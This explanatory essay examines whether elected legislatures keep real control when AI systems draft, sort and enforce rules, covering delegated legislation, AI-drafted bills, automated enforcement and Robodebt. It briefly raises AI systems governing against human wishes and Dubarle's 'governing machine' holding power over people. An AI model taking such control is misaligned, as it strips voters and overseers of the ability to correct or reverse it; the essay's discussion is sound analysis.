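# Whether human government stays meaningful when AI systems make or enforce the rules

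## How rules are made and enforced, and what handing the work to AI means

Governments act on people largely through rules, meaning binding general norms backed by the state, such as statutes, regulations and officials' standing instructions. In a democracy, elected representatives hold the legal right to decide which rules apply, and voters can replace the representatives. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do a growing share of the work around those decisions, from drafting legal text to picking out people who may owe tax. If AI systems came to do most of this work, parliaments and elected governments could still sit, debate and vote, but whether their votes would decide anything is disputed.

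Suppose a parliament meets every week to vote on a batch of new rules. An AI system spotted the problems, compared the remedies and wrote the texts. The members get a summary and the several hundred pages behind it, but they can follow only the summary. They vote yes. Other AI systems then apply the rules to taxpayers, landlords and drivers and send out the penalties, all without anyone abolishing the parliament or breaking a law.

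Legislators already routinely approve some rules that others have written. On 2 March 2026, the British House of Commons approved several draft orders one after another, with no debate in the chamber. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd March 2026* (2026), a copy of the official record, lists among them a change to the Scotland Act 1998 and money for a Caribbean development fund. Government departments had written the texts, and members of parliament (MPs) could approve or reject them but not amend them. Any discussion of worries about AI has to start from how rules are made now. Otherwise, people will blame AI for habits that ministers and civil servants formed long ago.

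### The steps in a rule's life

Take an invented rule: websites where people sell second-hand goods must report each seller's earnings to the tax office.

Somebody first has to put the problem on the agenda. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, ministers sit in parliament and hold office only while a majority there supports them. A minister usually raises the problem, prompted by officials, a lobby or a scandal, and the government decides how the House of Commons spends most of its time. In a presidential system such as that of the United States, voters elect the president and the legislature separately. The president can press Congress for a bill but cannot introduce one, and its party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing.

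The next step is to draft the bill. In Britain, specialist government lawyers write nearly all the bills that become law, on instructions from a department. In Washington, congressional staff and Congress's own drafting lawyers do much of the writing, and agencies and interest groups submit their own drafts. Members then propose and vote on amendments in committee and in the full chamber. A British government with a secure majority loses few of those votes, whereas American committees often rewrite entire bills. In Britain, both Houses then vote on the bill, and the monarch's assent is a formality. In the United States, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president may veto it. Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

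The statute will still leave many details open, such as how big a website must be before it has to report, when the report is due and which form to use. Legislatures usually give a minister or an agency the power to settle these details, and the resulting binding rules are called delegated legislation. An American agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final regulation. Congress can pass a resolution to cancel the regulation, though the president may veto the resolution. A British minister makes the rules by signing a document called a statutory instrument.

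Officials then take over in both systems. The tax office decides whether a particular website falls under the rule, looks for websites that have not reported, and fines them. A tribunal or court hears the appeals. Enforcement covers all of this, from detecting a breach to collecting the money. The last stage is review. Courts in both countries can quash a regulation that exceeds the power under which it was made. American courts can also strike down a statute that conflicts with the constitution, but British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The legislature can also amend or repeal the rule when it has time.

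Elected politicians vote on rules and amend them, and some set the agenda. Unelected lawyers and officials already do nearly all the other work of making and enforcing rules. So if AI did most of the steps, that alone would not prove that elected government had lost control.

### Delegated legislation

Delegated legislation is the closest existing parliaments come to voting on rules that someone else conceived and wrote.

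UK statutory instruments far outnumber Acts of Parliament. Parliament passed 25 public general Acts in 2024. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* (April 2026) reports that a single committee examined 1,324 instruments in the 2024–26 session. Matthew England (2024), in *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*, counted 459 that ministers laid before Parliament in about six months, under powers in 221 different Acts. The oldest of those Acts dates from 1939, so MPs who are long dead gave some of the consent behind today's rules. Other countries also delegate heavily. Parliament of Australia's *Parliamentary control of delegated legislation*, an older text, puts the typical Australian ratio at four regulations to every Act.

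Parliament's role depends on the procedure. Under the affirmative procedure, an instrument needs Parliament's approval to take effect or stay in force. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law when the minister signs it, but either House can annul it, usually within 40 days. In Matthew England's count, 270 instruments took the negative route after signature and 136 went to Parliament as drafts for approval. *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, in Erskine May, the standard manual of British procedure, notes that a great many others face no parliamentary control at all. Debate mostly happens out of sight, in committees of 16 to 18 MPs whose members are in effect chosen by party managers. In those six months, committees debated 154 instruments and the Commons chamber debated six.

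Parliament almost never rejects delegated legislation. One House or the other rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments between 1950 and 2016, or one in 10,000, according to the former Lord Chief Justice Igor Judge, cited in Mitchell's *The dangers of delegated legislation*. The Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* reports that MPs have rejected six negative-procedure instruments since 1946, the last in 1979. The foreword to Public Law Project's *Plus ça change?* (2020) claims that Parliament cannot vote an instrument down without a constitutional crisis, citing the trouble that followed when the House of Lords tried in 2015.

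The vote may still matter, because ministers may hold back rules they expect to be voted down. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments also reads the texts. It flagged 138 of the 1,324 instruments it examined, citing defective drafting 49 times and doubt about the minister's legal power 21 times. But it checks only legal and technical quality, not whether a rule is a good idea. A House of Lords committee examines policy effects, as UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process* explains, but both committees can only advise.

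### Language models, agents and the human in the loop

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. This lets it respond to a request in ordinary language by drafting a regulation, summarising objections or writing a reasoned ruling on a case. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, not from rules that programmers wrote, so nobody can simply look up why it produced one clause rather than another. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as databases, email or a payment system, and works towards a goal over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. Both work fast and can run in as many copies as the computers allow, so the speed at which officials write would no longer limit how many rules reach a parliament.

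People can hand over more or less of a decision to AI. The philosopher John Danaher calls governance an algocracy when algorithms structure and limit how people take part in, and understand, public decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, he argues that such systems endanger the legitimacy of those decisions, and he borrows three levels of human control from the debate about military drones. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody oversees it or can step in.

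He applies the grades to tax enforcement. In the first version, a program picks people to audit, but only when an official asks it to. In the on-the-loop version, it sifts the data constantly and issues recommendations, court summonses or even arrest warrants without being asked, and officials choose whether to carry them out. In the version without officials, the machines decide everything.

The middle case is harder to identify than it looks. One way to classify a system is to ask what happens if the official does nothing. A human is in the loop if nothing then happens to the taxpayer, and at best on the loop if the penalty goes out anyway. By that test, Danaher's summons, which waits for an officer to act on it, is closer to having a human in the loop than he suggests.

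The British procedures for delegated legislation match the same grades if the minister takes the machine's place and Parliament the human's. Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament must approve the instrument. Under the negative procedure, Parliament may reject it, but it stands if Parliament does nothing. Parliament is out of the loop for instruments that it never controls.

Under any of the grades, the person in the loop may not know when to object. Danaher distinguishes systems whose reasons people can state from systems that rely on factors too complex for anyone to follow. An official with full power to refuse decisions from the second kind may have no grounds for refusing any particular one.

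### Tool, delegate or ruler

Arguments about AI in government often run together three scenarios that call for different answers.

Officials can use AI as a tool. For example, a government lawyer might ask a language model for a draft, read it, rewrite half of it and approve the result. People still make the decision, perhaps faster or better.

In another arrangement, an elected legislature sets aims and AI systems write the detailed rules, decide the cases, or both, while the legislature keeps the legal right to take the power back. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020) sketches an extreme version, in which fully automated lawmaking and judging serve preferences that come from outside the system. Rental law, for example, would adjust itself to the state of the economy. The paper's sketch contains no evidence that this would work. Tagiew acknowledges that the preferences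 might come from the people, a dictator, the rich, or the few engineers able to maintain the system.

In the last, AI systems govern against human wishes. Danaher explicitly sets this possibility aside, and it raises the separate question of whether people can control AI systems at all.

Delegation is the main subject here, partly because it can happen without AI systems revolting or malfunctioning, and perhaps without anyone deciding to delegate. A lawyer who stops rewriting an AI system's drafts, and then stops reading them, has moved from using a tool to delegating, even though no statute records when this happened.

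People were already mixing these scenarios when computers barely worked. On 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed the mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book, *Cybernetics*, in the newspaper *Le Monde*. According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), the review was among the first articles in the general press on the new calculating machines. The activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted the French text in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would collect data on production and markets, estimate how people would react on average, and find the most favourable decision. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every field and could, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. He thought the machine was some way off,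 because people change the rules of the human game while they play it; the Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. By 1950, Triclot notes, Dubarle had cooled on the idea and wrote that there was plenty of time to think about it.

Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and answered that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity on its own. The real danger, he thought, was that some people would use such machines to tighten their control over the rest. He was judging the machines of his day, so his remark about crudeness doesn't settle whether today's machines could take control. A second warning, a few pages later, has held up better. Wiener wrote that a machine that learns need not decide as we would, and that anyone who tries to pass responsibility to it will find that responsibility coming back to them. He applied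 the same warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood.

### A working test of "meaningful"

Elected government can lose control even while all its formal procedures continue, so a test has to look beyond those procedures. As a working test, government by elected bodies stays meaningful as long as those bodies, and the voters behind them, can change which rules apply, understand what they are changing, and reverse the change afterwards.

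A parliamentary vote against a rule changes which rules hold only if the enforcement systems then treat people differently. Understanding a rule has to mean something like knowing who will gain, who will lose and what the alternatives were, well enough to have a reason for voting one way or the other. It can't require reading every line, since few MPs do that today. Reversal has to be practical as well as legal. A right to repeal is of little use if nobody still working knows how to run the tax system without AI.

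The test does not assess whether the rules are good or fair, so a parliament can pass it and govern badly. The Commons of 2 March 2026 probably passes, though not impressively. MPs could have refused the orders or asked a minister what each was for, and officials who knew how to administer the old rules were still in their jobs. The imaginary parliament has the same right to refuse. Whether it passes depends on whether a refusal would lead to a different rule or the same one reworded, and whether any member could tell which they had been given.

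## Making a rule: drafting, proposing and deciding

When a newspaper reports that AI has written a law, it usually means that a chatbot produced the wording. Somebody also has to decide what people must do, who is exempt, and what happens to anyone who disobeys. Somebody with the legal authority then has to make the text law by voting for it or signing it. In Britain, government lawyers draft most bills, ministers decide most of the content, and Parliament gives the bills legal force.

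Government lawyers draft laws but aren't called lawmakers, so drafting a rule can't be enough to make an AI system its maker. None of the systems described below can give a text legal force either. Whether an AI system makes a rule therefore depends on whether it decides the content. A reasonable test is to take one provision and ask whose choice explains why the law contains it rather than an alternative.

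The wording of a bill is hard to separate from its content. The tax committee of the US House of Representatives used to deliberately settle the policy before drafting the text. *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) says the work might start with a "conceptual markup", at which members discussed the policy before any bill text existed. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, then questioned the staff closely about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the bill. In the mid-1990s the committee began to demand legislative text before the meeting, and this sequence broke down. Today an aide can type an idea into a chatbot and get a bill without having to answer the kinds of questions Hussey asked.

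Wade Ballou, who headed the House's drafting office until 2024, gives an example of what the aide may miss: whether to provide money through a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Suppose the aide asks for help with childcare costs and the model writes a deduction. A deduction lowers taxable income, so it saves the most for people who pay the highest tax rates, whereas a grant can also reach parents who owe no tax. The bill now favours richer families, and possibly nobody decided that it should. An AI system comes closest to making a rule when, as here, its wording settles a question that nobody knew they had to decide.

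### The water meters of Porto Alegre

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, voted unanimously to stop the water department from charging residents to replace stolen meters. The ordinance took effect on 23 November. Six days later Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, announced on social media that ChatGPT had written it. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) reports that he hid this from his 35 colleagues because he thought the proposal would otherwise never have reached a vote. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, he had also picked a boring subject so that the ordinance would pass easily.

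ChatGPT's part was smaller than the headlines suggested, because Rosário's 49-word instruction, reproduced in Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*, already contained the rule that the department could not charge the owner for a new water meter after a theft. ChatGPT turned the instruction into eight articles and a justification within seconds. The text broke off at a character limit, and Rosário noticed only when the council's drafting section warned him, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT also added a provision he hadn't requested, exempting the owner from water bills until the department replaced the meter, and he kept it because he liked the idea.

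Rosário made this rule, including the extra provision for free water, which he saw and chose not to delete. The other councillors gave the rule force by voting for it, and its words would have had the same effect if a clerk had written them. But the councillors had no reason to read it suspiciously. Someone who approves a colleague's dull bill without reading it closely trusts that the colleague has thought about each article, and that trust is riskier when a chatbot wrote the draft. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called the episode a dangerous precedent. Within a day or so he had read more about it and changed his mind because "unfortunately or fortunately" it was going to be a trend.

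### Drafts in Westminster and Washington

*The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) investigation for the *New Statesman*, reports that an Act of Parliament already contains text written by a language model. An official told Dunn that a group working on AI in government was tempted to disclose this in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that the United Arab Emirates would be the first state to write laws with AI, but decided against it. The official is anonymous and the Act unnamed, so outsiders can't check whether the model contributed to the policy or only to minor wording. Dunn also reports that AI analysed departments' bids for money in the government's Spending Review of June 2025. This may matter more than the text in the Act, because a program that describes the bids can influence which ones look strong.

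The U.S. House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into bills, now receives many drafts that aides or outside groups have produced with ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. One person who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) repeats the remark from an August 2026 Politico report. The remark is an anonymous adviser's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the kinds of error that lawyers describe.

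A chatbot drafting a bill may define "state" as only the fifty states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists that mistake along with wrong citations of earlier statutes. If the lawyers miss the mistake and the bill passes, the exclusion becomes law even though nobody in the member of Congress's office chose it.

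The people who should catch such errors are busy and, on average, less experienced than they used to be. In the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for every bill that members introduced. Its 78 attorneys in 2025 had, on average, 22 percent less experience than those in the Congress of 2019–20, and 58 percent had served for less than a decade. The office received 72 percent more requests in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gizmodo. Both years opened a new Congress, so they are comparable, but the figures don't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

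Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told McQue (*Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*) that a lobbyist could hand AI-written language straight to a committee chair and see it pass without any lawyer reading it, though she knew of no case of this happening. Committees have also begun to use AI before any text exists. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that his subcommittee had used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help generate questions for members to ask them.

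An agency can issue regulations without a vote in Congress, so fewer people are involved than in passing a statute. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Gemini, Google's language model, could draft regulations. Attendees told ProPublica that the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. At a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he also said, "We want good enough." A staff member said the department had by then used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

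In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a regulatory proposal, but one person who was there recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into regulations' preambles "word salad". But an agency uses the preamble to explain why it chose this rule over others, and American law requires regulations to rest on reasoned decisions. If an official picks a rule and Gemini then writes the reasons, those reasons played no part in the choice. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns that judges can strike down regulations made with such shortcuts.

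Staff were supposed to do the remaining 10 to 20 percent, which one of them understood to mean proofreading. Meanwhile the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 attorneys. By July 2026 its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, was describing a different use for AI. He said it was speeding up rulemaking by digesting the tens of thousands of public comments that complex rules attract, according to *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026).

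### How much of the text comes from machines

In September 2026, The Economist ran parliamentary speeches through Pangram, a program trained to recognise AI writing, to estimate how common AI drafting was. The newspaper found that AI had drafted about one in ten of the words spoken in British parliamentary debates, up from almost none in 2024. Pangram flagged speeches by Australian and Canadian members at three times the British rate.

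Pangram's makers claim that it mistakes human writing for AI text once in 24,000 times, and researchers at the University of Chicago found an error rate near zero on longer texts. In The Economist's check, Pangram flagged very few speeches from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and those few were probably false alarms. A low rate of false alarms doesn't show how much AI text the program misses, so the estimate of a tenth may be too low.

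AI use varies widely around the average. More than half of British MPs barely use AI for speeches, while the heaviest user had three-quarters of his contributions flagged. Ministers and party leaders, who have speechwriters, hardly appear among the users, so the people who choose most of the content of British law mostly don't speak in a chatbot's words. These figures also cover speeches, not the drafting of rules, and Pangram doesn't distinguish an MP who asks a model to polish her own argument from one who asks it for an argument.

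The Economist mentions a Norwegian finding that a third of the laws proposed in the country's parliament contained AI text, but it gives the finding only one line and doesn't describe the method. "Contained" could mean anything from a whole bill to one sentence of background, so the figure supports little beyond the claim that drafters use these tools widely.

### Sorting what the public thinks

Governments also use AI to read responses to policy reviews. Britain's 2025 review of its water industry drew more than 50,000 responses. Consult, a tool built inside the government, sorted them into themes in about two hours at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. The government estimates that this method could save 75,000 days of manual work a year if every department used it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What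 Could Possibly Go Wrong?*.

Twenty-two hours spread over 50,000 responses is less than two seconds each. The experts must therefore have checked themes or samples, which is sensible, but it means that no person read everything the public sent. A complaint that only forty people made, and that Consult filed under a broader heading, might never reach a minister. Ministers would still decide what the new rules should say, but they would rely on Consult's summary of public opinion, and the way it arranged the options would influence their choice.

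Officials who read every response by hand also miss things when they are tired. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, thinks the larger problem is people gaming the process, since anyone can now generate thousands of plausible objections. People in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. Italy's Senate faces a similar flood of amendments and uses AI to group near-identical ones and flag those that look designed to waste time.

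In Estonia, an AI program found a mistake that legislators had voted for without using AI. A member of the public had built the program to check draft laws for errors, and it found problems in a text that had let online casinos escape tax, costing the state about €2 million a month.

### More detailed laws

The best case for AI drafting is that it could strengthen elected legislatures. Sanders and Schneier (2025) make this case for the US Congress in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*. They start from the fact that a legislature gives up power whenever it writes a vague law, because the executive then fills in the details. Every detail Congress puts into the statute is one an agency can't decide.

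Congress often wants to write specific laws. One study cited by Sanders and Schneier measured how precisely laws enacted between 1993 and 2014 set out which agencies and officials would share power. Significant laws passed under divided government, when different parties held Congress and the presidency, were 65 percent more complex than similar laws passed under a single party. A majority that distrusts the president wants to leave him little discretion. Congress gained another reason to be specific in June 2024, when the Supreme Court abandoned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

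Legislatures lack staff, and the state legislatures with the fewest resources copy the most text from other states and from lobbyists, who supply free drafts to serve their own interests. Sanders and Schneier expect an AI tool to do roughly the work of several extra staff in a legislator's office, at far lower cost. The legislator could then cover more subjects and settle more of the details in each bill, and would depend less on lobbyists for both.

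In a later essay about the Emirates, Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, the pair see AI's advantage as the ability to write separate provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases. The argument doesn't depend on speed because, they write, drafting rarely holds up a new law. Amending it, trading favours and reaching agreement take much longer, even when only a few royal families have to agree.

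More detail in a law gives the legislature more power only if legislators chose the detail. If a model filled in a thousand special cases in a farm bill overnight, the agriculture department would lose its discretion over all of them, but Congress would gain none over the cases that no member or aide had looked at. Whoever wrote the prompt might gain that power, or the model's guess might become law. Schneier on Security acknowledges a version of this danger, using political scientist Amy McKay's term "microlegislation" for loopholes that readers may not notice until the effects appear. AI could produce them in bulk for lobbyists. Drafting tools also don't remove legislators' motive to be vague, since hard choices make enemies and an agency can take the blame.

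Lawmaking had similar problems before AI. "A lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns," the law professor Ryan Calo told McQue, and members have long voted on enormous bills that no one person could understand. Still, an intern who writes a clause has to make some sense of the problem and can answer questions about it afterwards. Congressional staff who let AI draft reportedly no longer have to learn the issue as deeply. In the worst case, the chamber votes on a clause by relying on a member, who relied on an aide who hadn't thought it through.

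Sanders and Schneier suggest that AI could help here too, by answering members' questions about how a bill would affect their districts. That would be useful, but a member who checks a model's bill against the same model's summary is relying on a single source. TaxProf Blog's proposal seems better. It would use AI in a back-and-forth that recreates some of what happened in Hussey's drafting room. It takes a little longer, but the model can present the choice between a credit and a grant before it writes anything, so that a person decides.

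### Knowledge and judgment

Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, argues that AI can greatly strengthen what he calls the epistemic functions of lawmaking, such as gathering, comparing and communicating knowledge, but that legislative judgment should stay with institutions that have democratic authority. By legislative judgment he means setting the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Legal Theory Blog reproduces the abstract containing this argument in *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026).

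One of his reasons is that legislation creates something new, whereas what an AI system knows depends on the past. This reason is weaker than it looks, because human legislators copy too. Rosário defended his experiment by pointing out that councillors routinely reuse the wording of a similar law from another city. Responsibility is a stronger reason, because voters can remove a councillor who backed a bad ordinance, but ChatGPT holds no office from which they could remove it.

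Zamboni's line between knowledge and judgment works well for the final decision and less well for everything before it. Consult falls on the knowledge side, yet grouping responses into themes means deciding which complaints count as the same. A model that compares three remedies for water pollution supplies knowledge, but a person or a system has already left out a fourth. The childcare deduction looked like a question of wording but required a judgment about whom to help. A legislature that wants to keep judgment for itself therefore has to check what the machine left out as well as what it produced.

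Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, made a similar distinction in November 2026. She told members that AI could help them draft amendments but couldn't replace debate, and that they remained personally responsible for every legislative decision. Staff had been finding AI-written amendments that cited nonexistent laws. Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, also relates a case from the parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti. An AI tool had given a member wrong legal advice, and the parliament's experts needed two days to show that it was wrong.

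Those two days are a warning that a parliament won't have enough lawyers to refute chatbots' legal opinions one by one, because a chatbot can produce a confident-sounding opinion in seconds. The parliament has required its staff to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but the rule doesn't currently cover speeches or amendments by members, who carry the responsibility. Extending it to them may require a change to the parliament's Rules of Procedure.

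### Rules that change overnight

So far, a person has always decided whether a draft becomes law. The most ambitious plan to shorten that stage comes from the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies whose people don't directly elect legislators. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and issue legislation up to 70 percent faster. A government white paper of January 2026 went further, proposing a "digital twin" of the country's regulations, a live computer model that monitors data and proposes amendments in real time, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Under the proposal, humans would still make the decisions at every critical point.

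In November 2026 the system was still under construction. Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the cabinet, said the government hoped to offer it to federal and local bodies the following year, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). AI agents would look for gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. The cabinet also aims to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. The Emirates has no elected legislature, so its experience can't show how such a system would affect one.

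Suppose a democracy requires second-hand websites above a certain size to report their sellers' earnings. Parliament passes one Act, which lets an AI system set the size threshold and revise it every night without anyone reviewing its decisions. A website that was too small to report on Monday may have to report on Tuesday. The Act makes every version binding, but it is unclear whether the MPs who voted for the Act made Tuesday's threshold.

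Whether Parliament or the AI system made Tuesday's rule depends on the instructions in the Act. If the Act starts the threshold at £1 million of sales a year and raises it with inflation, Parliament made every version, because anyone with the inflation figures could calculate the new threshold. If the Act instead requires the system to set whatever threshold best reduces tax evasion without harming small businesses, many different numbers would fit the instruction. Each night the AI system chooses one by weighing lost tax against paperwork for small firms. By the earlier test, the AI system made Tuesday's rule, because it chose the content and Parliament had set only the aim.

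The existing safeguards don't suit a threshold that changes daily. Parliament usually has 40 days to annul an instrument, and the system would replace the threshold some 40 times in that period. MPs would be debating a number that had ceased to apply weeks earlier. Requiring a minister to sign each revision would put a person back in the process, but a minister who signs 365 thresholds a year is unlikely to have compared many of them with the alternatives.

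A more careful Act could set limits. It might require the threshold to stay between £500,000 and £2 million and to move by no more than a few percent a month, with thirty days' notice to websites. Parliament would then set the limits and the AI system would make the rule within them, just as ministers now fill in details under an Act. Countries' constitutions differ in how much they let a legislature delegate in this way.

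The difference shows when someone complains. Suppose the threshold drops, and a woman who runs a small website for used bicycles asks her MP why she now has to file reports. With a formula in the Act, the MP can explain the calculation and, if it seems unfair, propose a different one. Under the open-ended instruction, he can tell her that he voted four years ago to reduce tax evasion, but he would have to ask the system why the threshold dropped.

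## Enforcing a rule: what officials' discretion contributes

Dutch law once offered grants to gifted students without money, and officials had to decide who counted as poor. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how they did this. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept bad accounts. They gave one girl less than a boy would have got because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. A student who wanted to know how grants were actually decided would have learned more from the staff than from the statute.

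In 1980, the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that policy is in important ways "actually made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers", a passage that Bovens and Zouridis quote. He was writing about street-level bureaucrats, public employees such as police officers and welfare workers who deal with people directly and have a lot of discretion, meaning room to decide whether and how a rule applies in a given case. For example, if a patrol officer lets off everyone driving less than 10 km/h over the limit, the effective limit on that road is higher than the legal one.

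Whoever applies a rule therefore decides part of its content. When a machine takes over an official's job, a person or a system still has to decide that part.

### From the counter to the computer

The Dutch grants office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, to store records and print decisions. A computer can print standard decisions only if somebody has defined standard categories of student, so each automated step forced the office to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each grant, but they just pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail. From then on clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

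Bovens and Zouridis call the end point of this process a system-level bureaucracy. Hardly anyone there handles individual cases, and the people with discretion are the designers, lawyers and IT staff who turn the statute into software. They have to choose a definition for every vague term. The designers of the student grants system, for example, chose a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every student in the country rather than just one caseworker's cases.

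Parliament itself took some choices away from officials by writing the 1986 Act in such detail, and it could fairly claim to have made those choices. But Bovens and Zouridis found that politicians had approved the laws and the computer budgets one at a time, without ever openly debating whether they wanted this kind of administration.

### Finding, deciding and preventing

Machines can enforce a rule, such as a speed limit, by finding breaches, deciding cases, or making a breach physically impossible.

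Dutch police officers once had to notice a speeding car and stop it, and they might then let the driver off with a few stern words. A roadside camera photographs the number plate of every car that passes too fast.

Since 1990 Dutch computers have also decided the cases. Police staff enter the camera's data, and a central collection agency's system then sets and sends the fines with no human involvement. Driving 15 km/h too fast costs a fixed amount whatever the circumstances. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this by the time Bovens and Zouridis wrote. Drivers may appeal to a prosecutor, though few do, and that prosecutor is the first person to consider the case. At first the agency didn't print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

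In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, the legal philosopher Günther (2026) compares a concrete speed bump with a car whose control module detects the speed limit and prevents the car from exceeding it. A driver can still take the bump too fast and wreck the suspension, but the control module leaves her no choice about speeding.

The differences matter to someone rushing an injured passenger to hospital. If a patrol officer stops her, she can explain herself on the spot. If a camera catches her, she can at least try to explain on appeal. In the controlled car she arrives late, and because nobody has accused her of anything, there is no appeal at which an official might learn that the rule needs an exception.

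### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

A speed limit looks like the easiest rule to automate, because the law gives a number and the driver is liable whatever her reasons. To test this, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti fitted a car with a sensor that recorded its speed over an hour-long commute, and asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of the limit (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability?*). The programmers were computer science students and the limit was 55 miles per hour (Beyer, *Can We Harness AI?*, 2023). Hartzog and Conti presented the results at Stanford Law School in April 2013 (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

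The students soon found that the speed limit doesn't settle how to count offences. A police officer's speed gun takes one reading, so one speeding car gets one ticket, but the sensor took readings continuously. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers explain that the programmers had to choose whether to count every reading above the limit as a separate offence or a whole run of them as one. They also had to decide whether speeding for longer made the offence worse.

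The programmer's choice can matter more than the speed limit itself. Suppose a driver does 57 in a 55 zone for ten minutes while a sensor takes a reading every second. If each reading is an offence, she gets 600 tickets. If the whole run counts as one offence, she gets one ticket, and if the programmer allows a small margin, as many police officers would, she gets none. The legislature set the limit, but the programmer decided whether she pays nothing, pays one fine or loses her licence. If we judge who wrote a rule by whose choice explains its content, the programmer wrote that part of the law.

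The legislature could make this choice itself by adding one sentence to the law saying that a continuous stretch of speeding is a single offence. But someone would first have to notice that the law didn't say this, and nobody had any reason to while officers used speed guns. The experiment doesn't show that a real agency would choose badly, because the participants were students and an agency has lawyers.

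### Robodebt

In Australia, officials built a debt-collection system around a calculation that contradicted the statute, and the government used it for about four years.

Australians on welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight. Under the Social Security Act 1991, their benefit depends on what they actually earned in that fortnight, so a person with no work for a few weeks gets help during those weeks. The tax office has much less detailed information, showing what an employer paid someone over a period that may be as long as a year.

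The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years. Its staff picked out the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most suspicious, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, made the employer supply detailed pay records. They could claim a debt only after this process. The Royal Commission into Robodebt later described this older practice in an overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

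Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and removed most of that work. The system took the employer's total and prompted the person to explain any discrepancy online. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed that the total was right, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period. Where the average was higher than her benefit allowed, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back.

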